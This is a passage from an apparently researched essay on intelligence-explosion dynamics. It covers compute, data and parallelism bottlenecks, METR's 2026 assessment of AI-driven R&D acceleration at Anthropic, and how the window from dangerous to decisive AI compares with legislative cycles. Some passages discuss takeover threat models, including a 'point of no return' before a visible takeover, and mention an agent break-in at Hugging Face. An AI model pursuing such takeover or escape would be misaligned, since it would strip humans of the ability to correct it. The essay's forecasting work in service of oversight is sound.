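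Much of the result comes from the immediate speed-up. Even without further acceleration from the feedback loop, if software progress becomes eight times faster on the first day and stays at that speed, the company gets eight years of software progress in a year, which equals four ordinary years of overall AI progress. Whether r is above 1 matters more for the chance of fitting ten years of progress into one, because that requires progress to keep accelerating for some time.

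The size of the speed-up is hard to know. Davidson and Houlden drew partly on a survey of five researchers, whose answers ranged from twofold to twentyfold, and they write that they "don't put much faith in the specific numbers". They also assumed that nobody pauses to check whether the new systems are safe. More sceptical researchers, such as Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, doubt that software alone could keep accelerating beyond a tenfold gain in algorithms. That is roughly what the whole field has recently achieved in a year or so with software and chips together.

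AI researchers in general are more doubtful than Davidson and Houlden. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a survey in which the median researcher gave a 20 percent chance of explosive growth two years after AI reaches a high general level. The specialist estimates are also less independent than they look, which makes agreement among them weaker evidence. Davidson and Eth are among Chan's co-authors, and Parker Whitfill worked on both the main estimate of r and the best-known study of the shortage of chips.

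### Compute for experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, which requires chips. If a company replaced a thousand people with a million AI systems and bought no more chips, each system would have a thousandth as much computing power for experiments as each person had.

Ho and Whitfill considered this a serious problem for their estimates. They guessed that leading companies spend about two thirds of their research money on computing power and one third on people. In a standard economic formula, an input's share of spending indicates how much the output depends on it. If the workforce grew but its supply of chips didn't, it would get only a third of the usual returns. An r of 1.2 would fall to 0.4 and an r of 1.9 to about 0.6, so the loop would fade in all three fields.

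They also estimated r from company figures instead of counts of papers. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while language model training became about three times as efficient each year. These figures give an r just below 1 even before dividing by three.

Davidson and Houlden made a much smaller correction, lowering r from 4 to 3. If they had divided r by three instead, their remaining corrections would have brought it well below 1. Much of the disagreement over a software-only explosion is therefore about how far clever researchers can make up for a lack of chips.

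In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used 2014–2024 data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to fit two models of how research labour and computing power combine. Chan and colleagues read the data as ruling out a software-only explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If small experiments remain informative, labour can replace much of the computing power and the explosion remains possible.

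If the two inputs replace each other poorly, there is a ceiling on the speed-up. Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. The ceiling depends on a number called ρ, which is more negative the worse the inputs replace each other. When they have equal weight, the maximum speed-up is

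2^(−1/ρ).

This gives 32 when ρ is −0.2, but only 4 when ρ is −0.5. Epoch AI says nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research. Even the 30-fold ceiling would allow a year of software progress in 12 days.

Eth and Davidson offer several ways around the shortage. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power, which suggests small tests can reveal a lot about large systems. AI systems doing the research could also catch mistakes before an experiment starts and stop the experiment as soon as the result is clear.

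The reply that efficiency gains allow more experiments works only if the experiments stay the same size. If a company uses those gains to build larger and more capable models, and only tests near that scale are informative, the number of useful tests doesn't rise. Some algorithms also show their value only at large scale. The Transformer, for example, brings large gains with a lot of computing power but fairly small ones with little. Davidson has since written that this dependence on scale could "very plausibly" block a software-only explosion.

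A shortage of computing power seems the most likely friction to stop progress from accelerating, though it wouldn't necessarily prevent a large initial jump. Assuming a fixed supply helps isolate what software can do, but companies are unlikely to stop buying chips once research is automated, so computing power would probably grow during an actual explosion too.

### Data

People wrote most of the text that AI systems learn from, and Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will be too small to support even the current rate of progress. Companies have therefore turned to problems whose answers a computer can check. The model makes many attempts and learns from the successful ones. This works well in mathematics and programming, and partly in AI research, where an agent can change a training method and see whether the result improves. In biology, the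 agent may have to wait for laboratory results.

In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson looked for a shortage of data that could stop the loop and found two problems that he thinks would only slow it. The first is that today's models understand the Transformer because they have read millions of articles and programs about it. When AI invents a replacement, there will be nothing comparable to read, so AI may be worse at using its own inventions than ours. The second is that companies can pay human experts to produce better training examples only while the experts are better than the AI. After that, AI has to use computing power to make its own.

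Davidson argues that the data problems would lengthen every step by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive steps would have taken 4, 3 and 2.25 months. If each takes 50 percent longer, they take 6, 4.5 and about 3.4 months, so progress still accelerates. He would be surprised if these problems made the whole explosion take more than twice as long.

The argument depends on the handicap staying roughly constant. In the same example, if the handicap grew by a third at every step, the steps would stop getting shorter. Davidson expects AI to avoid this problem by learning from fewer examples, as people do, so that it no longer needs a large literature on each new method. That seems plausible, but learning from fewer examples is also one of the advances the explosion is supposed to produce.

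In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, says the need for data will definitely slow an intelligence explosion. He argues that AI must first master research, which involves many skills that take experience to learn, such as judging which experiment is worth running. Davidson agrees that a lack of data might significantly delay full automation. The two disagree more about what happens afterwards. A delay before full automation gives institutions more time in total, but it doesn't lengthen the explosion once it starts.

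### Tasks that people still have to do

AI may take over most research tasks and leave a few to people. If people must do a tenth of the work on a project and AI finishes the rest instantly, the project can go at most ten times as fast. For it to go a hundred times as fast, the human share has to fall to a hundredth.

Such limits loosen as automation advances, so its speed matters. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek, who found that an explosion could in principle occur despite tasks that are hard to automate, if automation is fast enough. Their model covers research on both software and hardware, so it gives less support to an explosion in software alone. Nobody yet has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

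Partial automation could also use up some of the gains before full automation arrives. If AI has already made researchers ten times as productive, the easiest improvements will be gone when it takes over the last tasks. Davidson and Houlden modeled a speed-up that builds gradually over five years. The chance of getting three years of progress in one was still about 60 percent, and the chance of ten years in one rose from under 20 percent to about 32 percent. They attribute this to starting earlier, when more improvements remained to be found, which let them assume more generous numbers.

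### Limits on working in parallel

A million researchers working for a day can't always do what a thousand would do in three years, because they duplicate each other's work and some discoveries have to come before others. Ho and Whitfill point out that the usual model puts no hard limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress, so a large enough workforce could achieve any amount of progress almost immediately. Philip Trammell has proposed a model in which the effect of extra effort depends on how good software already is. In his model, a company can improve software only so far beyond its current level at once, however many researchers it adds.

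Existing models allow for a milder loss through a number usually written λ. Doubling the workforce multiplies the pace of research by 2^λ. In the simple model above, λ is 1, so twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. When λ differs from 1, each doubling of software takes

2^(λ(1/r − 1))

times as long as the last. The threshold remains at r = 1, but a lower λ makes the acceleration more gradual.

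The estimate of 17 months depends heavily on λ. Chan and colleagues used 1.40, the average of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. Taken literally, this means that twice as many researchers make progress about 2.6 times as fast, although economists usually assume that λ is at most 1. With the same r and the same first doubling, the tenfold pace arrives after 23 months if λ is 1 and after about three years if λ is 0.6. Davidson and Houlden allowed for both crowding and the shortage of computing power, which lowered their equivalent of λ to 0.3. At that value, the tenfold pace arrives after about six years.

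The same calculation also assumes that progress starts at today's pace, but an automated workforce of millions would presumably be faster from the first day, which would shorten the explosion. If software progress jumped eightfold at once, as in Davidson and Houlden's median case, the first doubling would take about two and a half weeks instead of 4.5 months. The loop would then have to speed up progress by only another 25 percent to reach ten times today's pace. The estimated length of the explosion therefore depends at least as much on the initial jump and on λ as on r, which gets most of the attention.

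### Training runs and generation time

Companies can take three months or more to train their largest models. If every new generation took that long to train, researchers who thought a thousand times faster would still get at most four generations a year.

A company could use some of its efficiency gains to finish training runs sooner. In Eth and Davidson's example, training becomes 30 times as efficient, and the company cuts the run to a third of its length and uses the remaining factor of ten to build a better model. Davidson and Houlden added this to their simulations by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubled, which hardly changed the probabilities. Companies could also keep improving a model they had already trained instead of starting again each time.

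Ord thinks such models leave out an important limit, the minimum time it takes to go once around the loop, which he calls the generation time. For progress to become infinite in a finite time, the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into that time. In a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of their computers in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on. The times never add up to more than four years, however many doublings there are. But if a generation can never take less than a week, at most 52 fit into a year, and finite gains per generation can't produce infinite progress in a finite time.

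The minimum time needed to produce each generation of AI software limits how much progress can accelerate. Suppose each generation doubles the quality of the software, and the generation time falls from thirteen weeks to one but can go no lower. Progress speeds up thirteenfold, then continues at a steady rate of one doubling a week. Ord considers it quite plausible that progress will accelerate for a period, then continue at a very fast but steady rate, and eventually plateau. Some parts of the loop, such as improving scaffolding, can run in seconds, but he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

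A long gap between model generations can slow the explosion without giving institutions more to learn from. If software improves sixteenfold while the next large model is in training, outsiders may have no finished model at twice or four times the old level to study. Ord warns that larger jumps between releases would remove society's chance to learn from the harm done by intermediate systems. That chance is the main benefit people expect from a continuous takeoff.

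### How strong is the loop already?

AI can speed up its own development before it does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when this feedback would be strong enough for progress to keep accelerating with a fixed supply of people and chips. They calculate the strength of the loop by multiplying the effect of better algorithms on AI's capabilities by the effect of those capabilities on the speed of discovering new algorithms. They then add the direct effect of existing algorithms on finding new ones, which may be negative if the easy ideas are gone. Progress accelerates by itself if a 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises the rate of new improvements by more than 1 percent.

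Chan and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. They roughly calculated that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive to sustain an acceleration. Since coding agents arrived, the gain had been about 9 percent per point. Over ten points, 9 percent compounds to 2.4 times the productivity, and 15 percent to about four times. The feedback loop was therefore still too weak, but it was getting stronger. Chan and colleagues think newer systems have probably come closer to the threshold, which companies' own measurements may help to test.

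Cunningham and colleagues also point out that AI could improve much faster at AI research than at anything else. A system might become excellent at making training more efficient and remain mediocre at biology or persuasion. Such a narrow explosion would be less dangerous at first, although a system far better than people at writing software could still be very good at breaking into computers. Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, said in a note for METR (2026) that they did not find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

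People might not recognise the acceleration when it began. With r = 1.2 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, the second doubling would take four months. After fifteen months, software would be 16 times better, but the doubling time would have fallen only to about three months. Epoch AI estimates that training efficiency doubled every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a 95 percent interval of five to fourteen months. An observer with data that uncertain could easily mistake the start of an explosion for steady growth. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) adds randomness to the model that Chan and colleagues use, because the original equation gives a single date and cannot show how early anyone could detect the change. Ord adds that even good measurements would leave the outcome uncertain, since returns could rise or fall later.

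He also warns against assuming that AI progress is safe as long as growth doesn't run away. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace never rose again, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the human pace. If a safety rule then took three years to come into force, thirty years' worth of progress would happen in the meantime.

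## How fast was AI progress accelerating by late 2026?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed public evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research. METR spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal records of test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. The records covered unreleased models, but METR did not ask to try those models itself.

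Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR was very uncertain about the estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The published part of the case for acceleration relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed the assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9.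 Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

METR also ran the calculation for all developers together and got 1.4. It said the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the first explanation for the gap is right, Anthropic's acceleration was smaller than it looks.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it by October 2026, and that other factors had mattered a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts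 of model training by itself, although researchers told METR they saw "signs of life".

### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the material could help other developers go faster. That is plausible, since any competitor could use a list of what speeds up research, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check METR's main conclusion.

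The redactions matter most for judging whether AI progress will keep accelerating. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year. METR saw data on whether a shortage of chips for experiments could be a bottleneck, but almost nobody else can see those data.

METR disclosed some other limits on its independence. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. One team member received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

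### Did Anthropic speed up or catch up?

Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by a single jump when the company introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that this was a reasonable reading until METR added the unreleased models, which kept to the faster trend. A combination of a jump and faster progress still fits, however. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one, and this matched the data quite well. The difference matters for forecasting because a one-time jump is little guide to the next year's progress.

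The blogger nostalgebraist raised a broader objection in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. Scores on the ordinary Epoch index started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when developers began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. OpenAI's models accounted for nearly all of that acceleration. Anthropic's models showed no break until late 2025, when their scores also began rising about twice as fast. Nobody credited coding agents with the earlier break, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Anthropic may therefore have adopted large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did, in which case the industry as a whole sped up only once.

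This explains well how the faster pace began, and it fits the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, but it is less clear how well it explains why the pace has lasted. METR thinks AI is now the main cause, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking so.

### From a doubled pace to tenfold researchers

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more than two. She reasoned in three steps:

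1. A model's overall capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on the efficiency of its algorithms. Computing power has not grown any faster than before, so algorithms must supply the entire increase. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To get from two units to four, algorithms have to contribute three, which is three times as much as before. Cotra allowed for a range of two to three.
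2. Finding better algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour. A pace two to three times as fast then requires four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, researchers need still more help just to keep it up, so the speed-up today may be about tenfold.

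Cotra compares the speedup to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. This differs from giving each researcher the output of a team of ten, because teams lose time to coordination.

Anthropic staff, voting with emoji in informal Slack polls, estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR called this very loose evidence. Kwa (2026), also of METR, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code was as good and as concise as before, he concluded that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' productivity. Others at METR disagreed with him. A tenfold speedup is possible on these figures, but it has little support beyond the polls and Cotra's own model, while a speedup of more than twofold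 is better supported.

The second of Cotra's steps affects the result most. If labour counts for a third, as Ho and Whitfill guessed from companies' spending, one cubes the numbers instead of squaring them, and the speed-up is between 8 and 27 before any allowance for harder problems. If labour counts for two thirds, it is between 3 and 5. A larger number is not necessarily more alarming, because it results from assuming that labour contributes less to progress. If researchers had to become ten times as fast to double progress once, they would need another large multiple to double it again.

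Her argument also assumes that AI caused the whole doubling. Taken literally, METR's guess that AI caused 80 percent of the increase means that Anthropic would have reached 1.2 times its old pace without AI. If algorithms and computing power contributed equally, AI would then have made algorithmic progress 2.1 times as fast, not three times, and the matching speed-up in labour would be about 4.6 instead of 9.

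### Superintelligence within a year?

Cotra then argued that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. This conclusion depends far more on whether the acceleration compounds than on her estimate of researchers' speed. If the pace stays doubled, progress that would have taken ten years at the old pace takes five. If the pace doubles again after every two years' worth of that progress, it all takes less than two years, because the first fifth takes a year, the next takes six months, and each later fifth takes half as long as the one before.

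Chan and colleagues set the threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration at a 15 percent gain in research productivity for each point on the Epoch index. METR's trend line for Anthropic rises by about 29 points a year. If all of Cotra's tenfold speed-up had arrived during those 29 points, each point would have added a little over 8 percent. At 15 percent a point, researchers would have become almost 58 times as fast. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's scale may not match Epoch's and the gains may have come mostly in the last few months. Still, someone can accept Cotra's figure and doubt that the acceleration is self-sustaining yet.

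METR's main analysis fits one straight line to scores from before October 2025 and a steeper one to later scores. If progress is compounding, the later scores should curve upwards, but a year of noisy scores is not enough to distinguish a gentle curve from a straight line.

METR's result still surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who helped Cotra with her modelling, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. Such underestimates by experts are a reason to give the faster scenarios more weight, but not to accept any particular date.

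### Measures from outside Anthropic

Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers models from every major developer, began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested eight kinds of curve against four measures of capability. On three of the four, two straight lines fit best, with the line for models that reason at length two to three times as steep as the line for models that don't. Several accelerating curves fit nearly as well. The fourth measure, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

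More recent scores suggest that progress sped up again, but by less. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 154. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, which it considered ahead of the earlier trend. That is a gain of 20 points in about a year, 1.4 times the rate of roughly 14 points a year since September 2024. METR's figure for all developers is also 1.4, but comparing two models proves little when the uncertainty in the older score alone spans seven points.

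It isn't clear why Anthropic's index shows a bigger change than Epoch's. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch's. He would watch Anthropic's more closely, because coding agents could start a feedback loop.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss going back to GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its loss (or log-perplexity) measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that the record would show competitors where the company stood, but thought developers urgently needed shared safety measures. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and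 Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line with one bend to the 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the old rate.

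| Measure | When the pace changed | New pace compared with old |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch index, best score | April 2024 | 1.9 |
| METR time horizon | October 2024 | 1.4 |
| AECI, Anthropic's models | October 2025 | 1.9 (1.1–2.9) |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | 7.1 |

The sevenfold figure is the most striking and probably the easiest to misread. OpenAI made almost no progress in pretraining for nearly three years. GPT-5.2 had about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4, although it was a far better model (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The improvement came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure. GPT-4o and o3 also had similar losses, but they scored 127 and 149 on the capability index (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

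A long stall followed by a steep fall in loss could mean that OpenAI was making up for delayed progress. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum user pointed out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model of around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company had also failed to scale up pretraining in the two years before, so it had unused computing power. The user did not claim to have proved this explanation, only that METR should have treated it as the default. Averaging over the whole period gives it some support. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by 0.15 in about three and a half years, or 0.04 a year, which is about twice the old pace. Toby Ord has suggested that even the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4 and measured the loss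 on a small amount of data.

OpenAI's loss shows a break in early 2026 that does not appear in Epoch's index or METR's. In a research note of 5 December, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesized that the measures differ because some models gain more than others from producing longer answers. A day earlier, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, had published his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he called loss an excellent research tool but warned that it leaves out reinforcement learning.

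Anthropic has also tried to measure automation directly. In September 2026 it used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year. Claude's share of the work rose very steeply, but that share doesn't measure how much faster research went. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only a third faster.

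All these comparisons assume that equal steps on a scale are equally large. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI has this property, unlike degrees Celsius. One example is METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The time horizon could grow faster over the easier range without AI improving any faster. The overall trend is more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent,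 while one possible error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

### Tasks that nobody can grade automatically

Most of the evidence for acceleration comes from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. By contrast, it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice.

In its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its tests. METR's original graph showed the time horizon doubling every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that capability on some tasks is still growing exponentially, but that models do worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found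 none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Designing tests is part of METR's job, so this was a fair trial of one kind of research judgment. But the trial was small, and it measured the models' ability at one point in time rather than their rate of improvement, so models could still go from designing no useful tests to designing good ones within a year.

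*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes a stronger case for doubt, using data from inside OpenAI and Google. It compares the length of tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time at each company with the length extrapolated from benchmarks. The predictions were 33 times too long for OpenAI's work and 41 times too long for Google's. Some gap is unsurprising, because real projects are messier than test questions. But the measured length at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. This matters more, because a constant ratio between predicted and actual lengths would only delay the trend, while a growing ratio would flatten it.

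An AI that is excellent at well-specified work can still speed up research a great deal, since much of research is writing code and running experiments. People would then spend their time deciding what to try and judging the results. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends partly on how much of this deciding and judging AI can learn to do, and there is little public data on that from 2026.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

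Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety policy, contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress in overall capabilities twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research, and when AI, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs, is plausibly the reason.

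In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just under 2 but said it was plausible that the speedup exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed its early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low.

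Anthropic's position changed quickly in November, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In an amended prospectus, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November Cotra wrote that, by her reading of METR's assessment and the policy, Anthropic had already met it. The documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, in a second amendment to the prospectus, Anthropic said it had determined that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

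*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the last two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's direction. The policy counts expected as well as observed progress, so a forecast is enough to meet its threshold. It is still disputed whether Anthropic had crossed that threshold earlier, and whether the observed pace alone would qualify. The second question is hard partly because the policy and METR use different baselines. METR compared the past year with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been a slow period for Anthropic. The policy requires double the fastest sustained pace, a more demanding test that an observed 1.9 might fail.

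Roughly three months passed between the public statement that Anthropic had not yet met the threshold and the announcement that it had. At twice the old pace, the company would have made about six months' worth of progress in that time.

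## Is the time from dangerous to decisive capability shorter than a legislative or treaty cycle?

Several forecasts from late 2026 put the gap between the first dangerous AI and a decisive one at five months to almost four years, depending largely on which events mark the start and end. Ordinary laws and treaties mostly take two to eight and a half years to get from recognition of a problem to full compliance. In the longer forecasts, a light rule could reach full compliance before decisive AI arrives, but in all of them, work on a strict rule would have to begin before the first dangerous AI appears.

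### When did the window open?

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used on any earlier model. The company had not shown that the model could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, but it could no longer rule this out. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent two months later. Dangerous capability depends on what a system could do, so the window between dangerous and decisive capability may have opened in May 2025. But no attack followed, and legislators can learn little from a company's decision to be careful.

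OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. That is a better starting date for institutional learning because the harm was real and outsiders could examine what the agents had done. Starting there also shortens the window by fourteen months.

Some people count instead from the full automation of AI research, which has not happened yet. That seems too late to mark the start of the danger, since AI would already have been capable of serious harm for some time. But it is a sensible start for the fastest part of the window, which is often what people mean when they warn that institutions will have only months.

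### When would it close?

Decisive capability is harder to date because forecasters may use "superintelligence" to mean different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, distinguishes the development of an AI with particular abilities, the moment people no longer play a real part in AI research, the point of no return, and a visible takeover. The point of no return is the closest match to decisive capability, and it could come well before a visible takeover.

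In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) prefers to judge takeoff by its effect on physical technology. She imagines an AI in 2028 that can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, robotics and spacecraft, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make each year. Two people could agree on when this AI arrives but disagree about how much time institutions have, because one expects two years of progress per year and the other expects fifty. Cotra suspects that many people who aren't worried about an AI catastrophe expect very capable AI soon but think it will take a long time to transform the physical world.

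The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses two milestones that are easier to pin down. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define them roughly as follows:

- A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) exists when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers with no AI.
- A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

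TED-AI is a reasonable stand-in for decisive capability, because a government would struggle to correct systems that were better than its own experts at law, strategy and computer security. But the two are not the same, since a TED-AI might still depend on data centres that people could switch off, and a much less capable system might do irreversible damage by hacking.

### *AI 2027* and how events have compared with it

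*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known scenario with specific dates. In it, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, and the story then splits into two endings, one where the developers race and one where they slow down. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

AI 2027's supplementary *Takeoff Forecast* divides takeoff into stages. The first is a superhuman coder, which matches the best human coder on AI research tasks but works faster and runs cheaply enough to deploy many copies. A superhuman AI researcher comes next, then a superintelligent one. The forecasters acknowledged that they had to rely on intuitive judgment because there was too little evidence to extrapolate the speed of takeoff.

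By most measures AI has advanced somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, although most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the figure to about 75 percent in July. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put it at 70 to 90 percent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). As far as they could tell, the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, although the scenario had predicted it would.

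A twelve-month takeoff would last sixteen months if slowed to 75 percent of its pace, and about eighteen if slowed to 65 percent. Neither is long enough for a law like SB 53 to go from first bill to compliance.

METR's assessment of Anthropic later implied that AI had multiplied the company's pace of progress by about 1.7, which Lifland and colleagues calculated was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. AI was behind the scenario on most of the measures the forecasters had graded, but its estimated effect on research was ahead. METR's estimate may be too high, or the scenario may have underestimated how much a company can gain from AI that still makes many mistakes.

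### The current forecast

Members of the AI Futures Project have changed their forecasts a good deal in a year. In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Model* put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, before 2029. In November, after METR's report, all the forecasters thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down.

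They reached the November forecast by several methods.

| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
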